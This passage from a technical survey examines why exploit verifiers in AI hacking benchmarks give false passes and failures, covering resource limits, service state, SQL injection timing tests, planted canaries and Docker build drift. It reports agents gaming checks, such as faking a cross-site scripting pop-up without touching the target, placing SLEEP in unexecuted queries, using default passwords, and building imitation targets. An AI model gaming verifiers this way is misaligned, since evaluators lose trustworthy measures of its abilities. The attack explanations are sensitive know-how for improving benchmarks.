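Load can also make a sound exploit fail by pushing it over a limit. If a container exceeds its memory limit, the host kernel kills a process inside it. If that process is the target and it dies just before the bad memory access, the verifier gets no sanitizer report and returns fail. A verifier that accepts any non-zero exit code would return pass even though the bad access never happened, because a killed program also exits with a non-zero code. Sanitizers make both errors more likely because their records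 take up extra memory.

A time limit turns slowness into failure. If a run needs a random time T and the verifier allows L seconds, an otherwise perfect exploit has p = P(T ≤ L). An exploit that makes many attempts per run loses more gradually. The earlier example of a race, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, had p ≈ 63% when 10,000 attempts fit into a run. If a busy machine halves the speed, p falls to

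1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5000 ≈ 39%.

How the verifier records timeouts also affects the measured success rate. For the exploits that ran into timeouts, Zeng and colleagues calculated success rates only from runs that finished within five minutes, and they warn that these may differ from the true rates. Counting every timeout as a failure would have given lower rates.

The best measurement of the effect of resource limits comes from coding tasks, not exploits. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic ran the same tasks with the same Claude model and surrounding software under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended processor and memory allowance to no limit.

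| Resource setting | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Strict (1×) | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount (3×) | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits, a statistically significant difference. Between 1× and 3×, errors fell sharply but the score changed only within noise, because most of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3×, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Anthropic attributes this rise to agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

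A smaller experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, covered 227 problems with ten attempts each. Providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Only part of this effect applies to a fixed exploit. A saved file can't switch to a strategy that uses more memory when the limit goes up, so most of the gain above 3× doesn't apply to it. But a brief spike in memory use can still kill its process. If a verifier lost 5.8% of its runs this way, an exploit that otherwise always works would have p = 0.942. The real loss is probably smaller because most verification runs are much shorter and lighter than an agent's whole session, but nobody seems to have measured it.

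Strict limits caused so many errors because the system guaranteed each container a certain amount of memory and killed it as soon as it used more. Anthropic recommends setting the kill threshold above the guaranteed amount, at a level where scores under the two limits differ by no more than noise. Developers could choose a verifier's limits the same way, by running its reference exploits at both levels.

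Benchmark maintainers have since acted on these findings. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1 in May, some of the largest gains in pass rate were on tasks whose resources had been mismatched. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset time, processor and memory limits, and gave every task eight hours. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

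Sometimes the infrastructure prevents a task from running at all. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* gives the example of OpenAI, which ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Counting the missing 23 as failures instead of leaving them out would lower a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

### Limits in minutes and limits in turns

A benchmark can limit an agent's whole session by minutes or by turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley (2026) chose a limit of 300 turns for *ExploitBench*, their benchmark of 41 V8 bugs. They argue that a time limit penalizes models whose provider responds slowly that day. Anthropic similarly noticed that pass rates on coding tasks seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though it did not measure this formally.

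According to Lee and Brumley, the number of turns different models need to reach the same stage of an exploit varies about twofold, and the time varies more than tenfold. Their data support the general point better than the exact figures. The average number of turns needed to reach the patched code ranged from 32 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 144 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), a more than fourfold difference, and the times ranged from 169 seconds to almost four hours. At the stage of building the first V8-specific attack tools, average times differed by a factor of only about 2.4.

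They also cite *ExploitGym* as an example of the distortion: models averaged from 54 to 444 calls per task under the same two-hour limit. The time limit accounts for only part of this range. Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 54 calls, stopped after 14 minutes on average, often because it had judged the bug unexploitable. Among the three models that averaged more than 100 minutes, average calls ranged from 246 to 444, a factor of 1.8.

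More time helps some models. When *ExploitGym* extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes. A two-hour score therefore understates what Mythos Preview can do, but not what Claude Opus 4.6 can do.

A turn limit makes the comparison fairer when providers differ in speed, but it doesn't limit the work done within a turn. An agent could use a single turn to start a script that tries an exploit with a 1-in-16 chance of success hundreds of times. The verifier has no turns to count when it runs a finished exploit, so it still needs a time limit in case the target hangs.

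## Network and service state

In a crash test like CyberGym's, each run starts the target afresh. The program reads one file, then either crashes or exits normally. But a web application keeps running between requests, stores data that later requests depend on, and usually relies on other programs, such as a database server. The pass probability p of an exploit against a web application therefore depends on what happened before the run, including earlier attempts by the same agent.

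Each kind of state can cause errors in both directions:

| State | How a working exploit fails | How a worthless exploit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Database | An earlier attempt deleted the record that the exploit attacks | An earlier attempt deleted the record, and the verifier only checks that it is gone |
| Login session | The login token expires before the verifier replays the request | The verifier's browser is still logged in as an administrator, so an ordinary request returns private data |
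| Cache (stored copies of recent pages) | The cache returns an old page, and the request never reaches the vulnerable code | The cache returns a page that an earlier, working exploit produced |
| Rate limit | The server rejects the many requests that the exploit needs | The verifier mistakes those rejections for a server outage |
| Start-up order | The exploit arrives before the database accepts connections | The application is still setting up its database, and the verifier mistakes the changes for an attack |
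| Clock | The server's clock runs fast, so a valid token looks expired | The clock runs slow, so an expired password-reset link still works and looks like a security flaw |
| Certificate | The certificate has expired, so the exploit can't connect | The verifier can't connect either, and records a successful denial-of-service attack |

A certificate is a signed file that proves a server's identity, and it has an expiry date. If benchmark builders store a one-year certificate in a container image, an exploit that checks it can succeed on every run for a year and then fail on every run, even though the image hasn't changed, because containers take the date from the host. Builders can avoid this by generating a new certificate at each start, or by intercepting the target's requests for the time and returning a fixed date. Expiry is especially harmful when a benchmark scores patches, because an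 exploit that can't connect makes a useless patch look effective.

Public services can also change without notice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that changes to public websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use. This made the best open-source agent's score on the browser tasks 28 percentage points too low. Download addresses that stop working during a build cause similar problems.

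### Timing-based SQL injection

In SQL injection, text that an attacker sends to a web application becomes part of a command to its database. Often the application never displays the result, but the attacker can still get an answer by making the database wait. For example, the injected command might tell the database to pause for five seconds if the administrator's password starts with "a". Repeating such tests reveals the password one character at a time.

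In time-based blind SQL injection, the exploit makes the database pause, and the delay is the only evidence that it worked. The verifier therefore has to distinguish that delay from an ordinary slow response. If a simple verifier requests a five-second pause and passes any exploit whose response takes at least that long, a busy server can cause a failed exploit to pass. If the verifier stops waiting after five seconds, it misses a successful response that would have arrived at 5.3 seconds. The pause may also be longer than the attacker intended, because a database can run the pause command once for every row it examines, so a five-second pause takes 100 seconds over 20 rows.

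A better test varies the requested pause and checks that the response time follows it. XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking agents, does this, according to Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025). When an agent reports an SQL injection, XBOW asks it for two requests, one that makes the database sleep for one second and one for five. Ordinary code then sends both requests and measures the difference, which should be about four seconds. Some invented response times show how this works:

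| Situation | 1-second pause | 5-second pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working injection, fast server | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 4.0 s |
| Working injection, slow server | 7.2 s | 11.4 s | 4.2 s |
| No injection, slow server | 6.2 s | 6.1 s | −0.1 s |
| No injection, one unlucky delay | 0.3 s | 4.4 s | 4.1 s |

The simple verifier would wrongly pass the third case. The fourth case fools the comparison, so one pair of requests isn't quite enough.

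To see how much repetition helps, suppose an ordinary response takes 0.3 seconds, but 3% of responses stall for an extra time that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds. The verifier accepts a pair if the difference is between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds. A worthless pair passes about 0.3% of the time, when the second request happens to stall by the right amount. A working pair passes about 94% of the time, when neither request stalls. If the stalls are independent, the possible rules compare as follows:

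| Rule | Worthless exploit passes | Working exploit passes |
|---|---|---|
| One response of at least 5 seconds | 1.6% | 100%, if the time limit is long enough |
| One good pair | 0.3% | 94% |
| Three good pairs out of three | 1 in 37 million | 83% |
| At least two good pairs out of three | 1 in 37,000 | 99% |

Real stalls tend to cluster. If a server is getting steadily slower and the verifier always requests the longer pause second, the slowdown can look like a successful injection. Sending the requests in random order largely prevents this. The verifier's time limit should also be well above the longest requested pause, and a timeout should count as inconclusive, not as a failure.

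*CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 40 severe web vulnerabilities, originally tested for these attacks differently, by looking for a SLEEP command in the database's log. But a logged command may never run, for instance because it sits in a branch that the database doesn't take, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, some of whom had also built CVE-Bench, later documented this flaw and found that it inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

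A second error affected the tasks that require an agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent could reach that server directly over the same Docker network, and the verifier counted this as a success. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Rerunning the exploits would not have exposed either error, because the same invalid exploit could pass every time.

### Start-up order and multiple containers

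Another error in CVE-Bench did depend on timing. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents that revise their own instructions and tools, found it in version 2.1, which already included fixes for the two errors above. The verifier recorded the target's initial state and passed an attempt if that state later changed. On tasks that used WordPress, the verifier could record the initial state before WordPress had finished setting up its database. WordPress's setup changes then counted as a successful attack, so an agent that did nothing could pass.

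The result depended on whether WordPress or the verifier finished first, and that order can vary with machine speed. *CyberEvolver* fixed the error by recording the initial state only after WordPress had finished and the state had stopped changing.

A target with several containers can fail to start correctly in more ways than a target with one. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to build a vulnerable environment and an exploit from a public vulnerability report. The system reproduced 71 of 102 vulnerabilities. Many needed only one container, but others needed two or three. For CVE-2025-0665, one container runs the vulnerable client and another runs the web server it contacts.

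With two containers, a run can fail even when the exploit is correct and the vulnerable client is running, because the server isn't listening, the client can't find the server's address, or the network between them is down. If three containers are each ready in time in 98% of runs, and their delays are independent, all three are ready in only 94% of runs.

Docker Compose, a common tool for starting groups of containers, can start them in a set order. By default, it waits only for each container to start, and a database inside one may need several more seconds to become ready. A good readiness check performs a real operation, such as logging in and reading a known record.

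Lotfi and colleagues' system also generates tests for each attack's expected effect, such as a crash or a spike in processor use. The researchers had to check some effects by hand, including memory and processor exhaustion. These are easy to confuse with normal start-up, when a healthy service may also use a lot of processor time.

Some targets never start reliably. *CyberEvolver* excluded eight of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a collection of hacking-competition problems. Seven had network or Docker start-up failures, and the eighth lacked required files. Counting all eight as unsolved would have capped every score at 96%.

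### How often agents reproduce web vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents handle these environments. They collected 80 real vulnerabilities of seven types and built a working Docker environment for each by hand. They tried 20 agents on three vulnerabilities, then ran each of the best three agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI) with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models have since been superseded.

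The agents had to set up the application, locate the flaw and write a PoC, first as separate tasks and then together. For the separate tasks, the researchers supplied correct results from the earlier stages. They ran every experiment three times with a one-hour limit, did not allow a browser, and confirmed successes by hand. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the nine combinations of agent and model.

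| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Set up the environment | 20.0–38.8% |
| PoC runs without an error | 25.0–70.0% |
| PoC triggers the vulnerability | 8.8–21.3% |
| Whole process, one attempt | 3.8–13.8% |
| Whole process, at least one success in three attempts | 10.0–22.5% |

OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 had the best three-attempt result. Its PoCs ran without an error 70% of the time but triggered the vulnerability only 21% of the time, so a verifier that checked only for errors would have more than tripled its score. Its three-attempt success rate varied by vulnerability type, from 63% for prototype pollution, a JavaScript flaw that usually takes only a library to reproduce, to 0% for SQL injection, which needs a database.

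Environment set-up accounted for an estimated 79% of failures in single attempts at the whole process, based on figures from Liu and colleagues. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 failed to set up the environment 71% of the time, and single attempts at the whole process failed 90% of the time. This rough estimate assumes that set-up failed equally often in both tests. Liu and colleagues do not report an overall share of failures due to the environment or authentication.

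Authentication had a large effect too. The researchers gave the agents 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities with different amounts of help in logging in:

| Help with logging in | Average trigger rate | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply a login token | 50% | 67% |
| Instructions tell the agent to log in | 28% | 50% |
| None | 3% | 8% |

In the main experiment, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered no SQL injection vulnerabilities. When given a login token, it triggered two thirds of them, so much of its apparent weakness at SQL injection was difficulty logging in.

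Although these are failures of agents rather than verifiers, a verifier that replays a finished exploit with an expired token puts the exploit in much the same position as an agent that never had a token.

### Planted secrets

A planted secret, like the flags in *ExploitGym*, gives the verifier something more definite to check than a delay or an error. XBOW calls these secrets canaries, although they have nothing to do with the stack canaries that protect return addresses. Dolan-Gavitt describes them as long random strings that XBOW puts where an attacker should not be able to read them:

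- For attacks that read files or run code, XBOW puts the string in a file on the server, outside the folders that the website makes public.
- For SQL injection, it goes in the application's database.
- For attacks that make the server fetch a forbidden page, it goes on an internal web server that outsiders can't reach.
- For flaws in an application's access rules, a person puts it in another user's private profile or an administrator's page.

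Guessing the planted string is practically impossible, and a slow response can't produce it by accident. Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that tried to read the target's password file but, because of a quoting error in its command, read the one on its own machine. Both files have the same format, so a verifier that looked only for a password file could have passed the attempt. Checking for the planted string catches this mistake because the agent's machine would not have contained it.

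XBOW attacked each of thousands of applications 100 times for each type of vulnerability. With that many attempts, even a check that wrongly passed 1% of failed attacks would produce at least one false report for 63% of the applications without that type of vulnerability.

Canaries have several limits:

- **Intended behavior.** Some software for home file servers deliberately lets users read any file, so finding the string there doesn't reveal a flaw.
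- **Unintended shortcuts.** XBOW got many false "solves" from agents that logged in with default administrator passwords. It recommends changing those passwords and exposing only the network ports that the application needs.
- **Attacks that reveal nothing.** An exploit that deletes data or crashes a server may never read the string.
- **Reused strings.** If the same string stays in place for the next attempt, a log or cache may reveal it. *ExploitGym*'s fresh flags avoid this.
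- **Unreliable targets.** Canaries prevent many false passes but few false failures, because a working exploit can still arrive before the database is ready.

XBOW can't plant strings in systems it doesn't control, so it uses other checks there. One tests for cache poisoning, in which an attacker makes a cache store an error page and serve it to other visitors. The verifier first sends a normal request ten times and discards responses that vary. It then sends the attack, which should produce an error, and repeats the normal request to see whether the cache now returns that error. A random value in the requests keeps the test from disrupting the site for real visitors.

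Agents found ways around some of these checks. To check for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs on someone else's web page, the verifier opened a link in a browser and looked for a pop-up message. One agent submitted a link that contained the pop-up code and never used the target's page.

### Resets and flaky invariants

A verifier needs to reset the target between attempts, as one vulnerability in *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows. A flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, lets a user delete another organization's project, and the verifier checks whether a particular project has disappeared. If nobody restores the database after a successful attack, a second run of the same exploit has nothing to delete, and an exploit that doesn't work would pass if the verifier looked only at the final state.

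Restarting a container usually doesn't restore its original state, because changed files survive a restart. Creating a new container from the image removes those changes, but databases often keep their data in a separate storage volume that has to be reset too. In one NYU CTF Bench task, repeated connections left processes running until the container ran out of memory, so earlier attempts could make a later one fail. *CyberEvolver* added code to clean up those processes.

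BountyBench covers 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems, and its builders set up the servers and databases by hand. They also wrote invariants, checks that should pass as long as the system is healthy. For Lunary, some of these run immediately before and after the exploit to check that the service is available, protected data is intact, and no confidential text has leaked.

A flaky invariant has opposite effects in different tasks. When an agent is looking for vulnerabilities, a failed invariant check after the exploit counts as a success. This rule helps when an exploit causes damage that it doesn't detect itself, such as one that crashed PyTorch Lightning. But if the availability check fails at random 2% of the time, a worthless exploit will pass about as often.

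When an agent writes a patch, a failed invariant counts against it. The invariants for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, include 10,572 tests. If each test failed at random once in 100,000 runs, a perfect patch would still fail at least one about 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran each invariant several times and fixed or removed the flaky ones. Repeated runs catch frequent failures more easily than rare ones. An invariant that fails 2% of the time has an 82% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

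BountyBench also starts new servers and databases for each patched version that it tests, so one run's changes don't affect the next. Its rule for finding vulnerabilities can still reward a flaky exploit. The exploit must work on the original system and fail on at least one patched version, where each version fixes a different known vulnerability. Suppose an exploit uses some other flaw that none of the patches fix, and works in 90% of runs on every version. With m patched versions, it wrongly gets credit for a known vulnerability with probability

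0.9 × (1 − 0.9^m).

This is 9% with one patched version and 24% with three, because each extra version gives the exploit another chance to fail at random. Rerunning the exploit on the version where it failed would expose most of these cases.

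## Dependencies and build environments that change over time

Resetting a target between attempts restores an existing build of the program. Rebuilding the program from the same instructions is less reliable, because the instructions usually download other software that changes over time. A year later, the same script may produce a different program or fail.

The instructions are often a Dockerfile, a text file that lists the steps for making a container image. Each step can give a different result later:

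| Step in the script | What may have changed a year later |
|---|---|
| Start from a base image called `python:3.11-slim` | The name is a tag, a label that maintainers can move to a newer image |
| Install a library without naming a version | The installer picks the latest release, which may work differently |
| Install a compiler from the operating system's package archive | A newer compiler may reject old code or arrange the program's data differently |
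| Copy the main branch of another project's code | The branch contains a year of new commits |
| Download a file from a fixed address | The project has moved, and the address no longer works |

PCRE, a library for matching text patterns, moved its code from an older server to GitHub, which broke build scripts that used the old address.

### A failed build, a missing bug or a new bug

A failed build is inconvenient, but the build tool stops with an error, so nobody mistakes the result for a verdict on an exploit.

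A build can also succeed but produce software that no longer contains the bug. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in the Python library sqlparse, which parses SQL. A deeply nested list makes the library call itself until Python stops it with an error. The flaw is present in version 0.4.4 and fixed in 0.5.0. A script that installs sqlparse without specifying a version now gets a fixed release, so the library installs and runs normally, but a correct PoC fails every time.

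A dependency update can change how a bug behaves without removing it. For example, a newer image library might reject a malformed file before the file reaches the faulty code in the main program. The pass probability p then drops to zero, although another file might still trigger the bug.

The rebuilt program can also contain a new and unrelated bug. If an exploit's input triggers the new bug first, the program crashes before it reaches the intended one. The effect on a differential check depends on which builds contain the new bug:

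- If both builds contain it, both crash, so a working exploit fails.
- If only the vulnerable build contains it, perhaps because someone rebuilt the two on different days, a worthless file that triggers it passes every time.

Building both versions with the same dependencies prevents the false pass but not the false failure. To notice a missing or new bug, someone has to rerun the reference exploit on both builds and check that the crash report shows the expected error in the expected place.

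### ARVO's method

The largest study of this problem is the main part of *ARVO* (June 2026), whose smaller test on Linux kernel bugs came up earlier in the discussion of race conditions. Mei and colleagues tried to rebuild old OSS-Fuzz bugs from source and trigger each with its original input, counting a bug as reproduced only if it passed a differential check.

OSS-Fuzz builds a program by using a Dockerfile to download the source code and its dependencies, then running a build script to compile them. Its official reproduction tool restores the old version of the main project but uses the current version of everything else. This can break the build. For example, the image editor ImageMagick relies on 15 separate components whose interfaces change often, and its old build script usually can't compile their latest versions. Even if each component independently had a 95% chance of staying compatible,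 all 15 would do so only 46% of the time.

ARVO uses three techniques:

1. It changes the build as little as possible. The official tool prepares the container and then swaps in the old source code from outside, which discards any changes that the preparation steps made to the source. ARVO intercepts only the commands that download something and leaves the other steps alone.
2. It controls the version of every component. Each intercepted download fetches the version that matches the bug. If OSS-Fuzz didn't record an exact version, ARVO chooses one by date, which is less precise.
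3. It repairs missing downloads. ARVO searches the build's error messages for failed downloads and skips files that the target doesn't need, such as documentation. For the rest, a person finds a working address, and ARVO reuses it for every project that needs the same file.

The third technique takes little work because many projects share the same dependencies. Mei and colleagues found only 53 distinct missing resources over eight years, or about seven a year. Finding replacements takes them a few hours per season.

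They compared ARVO with the official tool on 100 randomly chosen bugs:

| Components in the project | Bugs | Official tool | ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 81 |

The official tool reproduced none of the 24 bugs in projects with five or more components, while ARVO reproduced 21 of them. A benchmark limited to bugs the official tool could reproduce would therefore consist mostly of bugs in simple projects.

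### What each technique contributes

Mei and colleagues then switched off parts of ARVO and retried the 81 bugs. They left the first technique on and instead tested the related measure of compiling each bug in a base image that matches the original one, with a suitable compiler and system tools.

| Switched off | Still reproduced | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of missing downloads | 54 | 27 |
| Matching base image | 50 | 31 |
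| Version control of dependencies | 46 | 35 |
| Repair and base image | 46 | 35 |
| Version control and repair | 42 | 39 |
| Version control and base image | 37 | 44 |
| All three | 34 | 47 |

The paper's success rates for these results, such as 66.7% without repairs, are percentages of the 81 bugs, not the original 100. With all three parts turned off, ARVO reproduced 34 bugs, about as many as the official tool, which reproduced 37.

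The three separate losses add up to 93, almost twice the 47 bugs lost when all three parts were off, so many bugs must need more than one part. If every bug lost in a combined test would also have been lost by switching off at least one of those parts alone, the counts imply that 22 bugs needed all three parts, two needed exactly two, and 23 needed only one. Someone who fixes library versions but ignores the compiler and dead download links would still lose many old bugs.

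### Why 81% and 69% are both right

The full dataset contains 6,138 reproduced bugs from 311 projects, out of 8,921 that Mei and colleagues took from OSS-Fuzz. That is 69%, compared with 81% in the sample. The gap is probably not due to chance. If the true rate were 69%, a random sample of 100 would include 81 or more reproduced bugs only about once in 200 tries.

The 69% is lower than the 81% mainly because the full run wasn't finished. OSS-Fuzz had moved to a new issue tracker, which forced the researchers to rebuild the whole dataset. The 69% also counts only bugs for which ARVO had located the fix, and that search requires compiling many versions of the same program. Some projects, such as the office suite LibreOffice, take several hours to compile once. The 81% is the better estimate of how well the method works, since the 69% measures how much of the dataset was ready in June 2026.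 If 81% held for the whole collection, ARVO would eventually reproduce about 7,200 bugs.

The latest rebuild took about four weeks on a 192-core server, or roughly 21 core-hours for each reproduced bug.

### Evidence of bugs that vanish or hide

When a rebuilt program doesn't crash, either the rebuild or the original report may be at fault. OSS-Fuzz keeps the original binary for each crash, so Mei and colleagues could run the original input on that binary. If that didn't give the expected result, they blamed the report and removed it. They removed 1,519 of 10,440 reports this way, some because the crash was inconsistent. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it also removes many flaky bugs, so ARVO's success rate applies mostly to bugs with a high p.

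A crash can also stop without anyone fixing the bug. OSS-Fuzz once recorded a change to a README file as the fix for a memory error that developers didn't fix until almost two years later. Mei and colleagues checked a sample of the fixes ARVO identified by hand and estimated that 89.4% were correct. Most of the wrong ones were changes that stopped the crash but left the flaw in place, such as new compiler settings or changes to the small test program that feeds inputs to the target. A library update can also stop a crash without removing the flaw.

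That estimate comes from bugs that also appear in another dataset. Those bugs average 0.83 dependencies, compared with 4.05 across ARVO, so the error rate could be different for more complicated projects.

Another experiment gives an idea of how often an old input stops working when the code around a bug changes. Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 old bugs back into a single version of ghostpdl, a program that processes printable documents:

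| Result | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The old input triggered the intended bug | 45 |
| Another bug crashed the program first | 63 |
| The old input no longer triggered the bug | 42 |
| The researchers couldn't cleanly undo the fix | 27 |

Only the last group failed visibly. In the other 150 cases, the researchers could restore the old code, but the input triggered the intended bug only 30% of the time. Ordinary drift should cause fewer failures, because this experiment moved bugs between versions of the main program and put many bugs into the same code. The result still shows why a successful build is weak evidence that an old exploit will work.

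ARVO may also have counted some crashes caused by a different bug from the one it was trying to reproduce. It didn't strictly require the new crash to match the original crash's type and address. Checking that the fixed version doesn't crash also fails to rule out an unrelated bug that crashes only the older version.

### Reproducing vulnerabilities by hand

Before ARVO, the standard reference was a manual study by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*. Five analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory errors reported in Linux software over 17 years. The work took 3,600 hours, almost ten per vulnerability.

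The analysts first used only the public reports and a set of standard assumptions, and reproduced 54.9%. Extensive debugging and informed guesses raised this to 95.9%, or about 353 vulnerabilities. (Later papers, including *ARVO*, often give 368 as the number reproduced, but that was the number attempted.)

Missing information caused much of the trouble. More than 87% of the vulnerabilities had no details about installation options, and 22.8% had none about the operating system. When a report didn't name a system, Mu and colleagues used a version of Linux released in or slightly before the year of the report. They did by hand what ARVO does with its matching base image, and ARVO's 31 lost bugs suggest the choice was sensible.

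The two success rates measure different things. ARVO always had an input that had once caused a crash, while 11.7% of Mu and colleagues' cases lacked a PoC and 26.4% lacked instructions for using it. ARVO also depends on OSS-Fuzz's detailed records, so its low cost per bug wouldn't carry over to a vulnerability known only from a short public description.

A newer manual study, *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between first attempts and final results. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities of 32 types from published PoC reports. They reproduced 28.0% directly, and 78.7% after combining information from several sources and using language models to fill gaps and diagnose errors. The main obstacles were incomplete reports and setting up the environment.

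### A stored image and a Dockerfile are different promises

A benchmark that "uses Docker" is not necessarily reproducible, because its builders may share either a finished image or only the Dockerfile that produced it. A stored image contains the same files each time it starts, but rebuilding from a Dockerfile can produce different files if the base image or packages it uses have changed.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, found scientific papers that equate Docker with reproducibility. To test this, they collected 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Of these, 3,836 (72%) still built. A missing base image explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures.

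None of the new images had the same hash, a short fingerprint calculated from an image's exact contents. That result alone means little, because a changed date is enough to change the hash. Comparing the contents is more informative. For 1,096 images, the researchers could list the software packages in both the old and the new version:

| What stayed the same | Images |
|---|---|
| Same packages, in any version | 573 (52%) |
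| Same packages and major versions (the 3 in 3.11.4) | 406 (37%) |
| Same packages, major and minor versions (the 3.11 in 3.11.4) | 271 (25%) |
| Same packages in exactly the same versions | 70 (6%) |

Only four images had identical files throughout. If the compared images are typical, a Dockerfile from 2023 had about a 5% chance of both building and installing exactly the same package versions.

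Malka and colleagues didn't run any exploits, so their result doesn't show that 95% of exploits would stop working. Many of the changed packages would be unrelated to a given vulnerability, and in half of the images, fewer than 3% of packages differed by more than a small update. But security fixes often arrive as small updates, so even a minor change can remove the bug that a benchmark needs.

Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building. Common recommendations for writing Dockerfiles, including pinning, explained little of the variation among the other projects.

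Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, asked a narrower question: does a Dockerfile give the same image if someone builds it twice on the same machine? The study sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Of these, 1,123 (56.1%) produced an image at all. Solarin then compared two clean builds of each:

- 30 (2.7%) were identical.
- 209 (18.6%) became identical after Solarin made Docker use fixed timestamps.
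- 884 (78.7%) still differed.

Solarin's 56.1% isn't comparable with Malka and colleagues' 72%, because every build in Malka's sample had worked before. Some of Solarin's builds may never have worked, and others failed because of download errors or timeouts.

Among the builds that still differed, all had different timestamps or other file details, and 78% had files in a different order. System logs differed in 43%, and caches or small databases in 37%. Most of these differences wouldn't affect an exploit, but 20% of the builds had differences in compiled code, which could change how a program arranges its memory. Some of those are harmless too, such as the dates that Python stores in its compiled files.

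Solarin's study measures randomness in the build process, and Malka and colleagues' study measures drift. A Dockerfile can fail Solarin's test because of a log entry and still build a working copy of the vulnerable program. It can also pass that test today but install a patched library next year.

Stored images avoid most of this drift, but they still depend on the host's kernel, which is why a kernel update could make AddressSanitizer crash inside an unchanged container. Stored images can also be lost. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of the original images had been stored, but 2,079 of them (57%) were no longer available.

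A stored image is enough to check whether an input crashes a program. A benchmark that asks for patches also has to recompile the program with the agent's changes, and a researcher may want to recompile it to add a different sanitizer or search for the commit that fixed a bug. ARVO provides 12,276 stored images, a vulnerable and a fixed one for each bug. Each image includes a command for recompiling the program.

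### When an AI agent builds the environment

CVE-Genie uses AI agents throughout. It starts from an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities and looks up the affected software. One agent plans the installation, another carries it out, and a third reviews the result. Other agents write an exploit and a verifier. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the same virtual machine, but the agents reinstall the target each time, so two attempts can produce different environments.

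If one attempt installs the vulnerable library and the next installs a patched one, the same exploit will pass and then fail. This difference is agent variance because it comes from the agent's choices during installation.

Ullah and colleagues found three common mistakes when they tested models for this job:

- If the installation failed, the agent built a simplified imitation of the target.
- It installed the latest version of a package, not the vulnerable one.
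- It assumed that a server had started without checking.

The first two can produce an environment that works but doesn't contain the right bug. The reviewing agent looks for all three. Its feedback usually got minor problems fixed in one round, but serious ones, such as an imitation target, remained even after five.

Ullah and colleagues ran the system repeatedly on 60 vulnerabilities to see how much the results varied. They examined 25 runs by hand and found that the variation came mainly from the building phase. In one case, an attempt failed because an agent changed PATH, the list of directories where the operating system looks for programs. A new attempt in a clean environment succeeded. Exploit writing was more stable once the target was running, partly because a description of the vulnerability guided the agent. Liu and colleagues had similar results for web vulnerabilities, where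 setting up the environment also seemed to cause most failures.

The number of reproduced vulnerabilities leveled off at the seventh run. After each run, the researchers kept the successes and retried only the failures, so the total could never fall. The experiment measures how many retries the system needs to reach its limit, but not how often an earlier success would have failed if the agents had started again.

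In a larger test, CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) in up to three runs each, at an average cost of $2.77. It used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. For another 198 vulnerabilities, all three runs ran out of money or time. About 80% of those cases were due to cost, and around two fifths of the cost overruns happened during the building phase.

The researchers checked 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures by hand. All 50 successes were correct, but 12 of the failures had a correct exploit that the system had rejected for lack of proof. Some verifiers relied on fixed limits, such as a three-second cutoff for a denial-of-service attack, so the same exploit could pass on a slow machine and fail on a fast one.

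After a success, CVE-Genie saves a snapshot of the virtual machine along with the exploit and the verifier, according to the paper's earlier version, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). Rerunning the exploit from that snapshot doesn't require an agent to make the same installation choices again.

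## How unstable verification distorts benchmark scores

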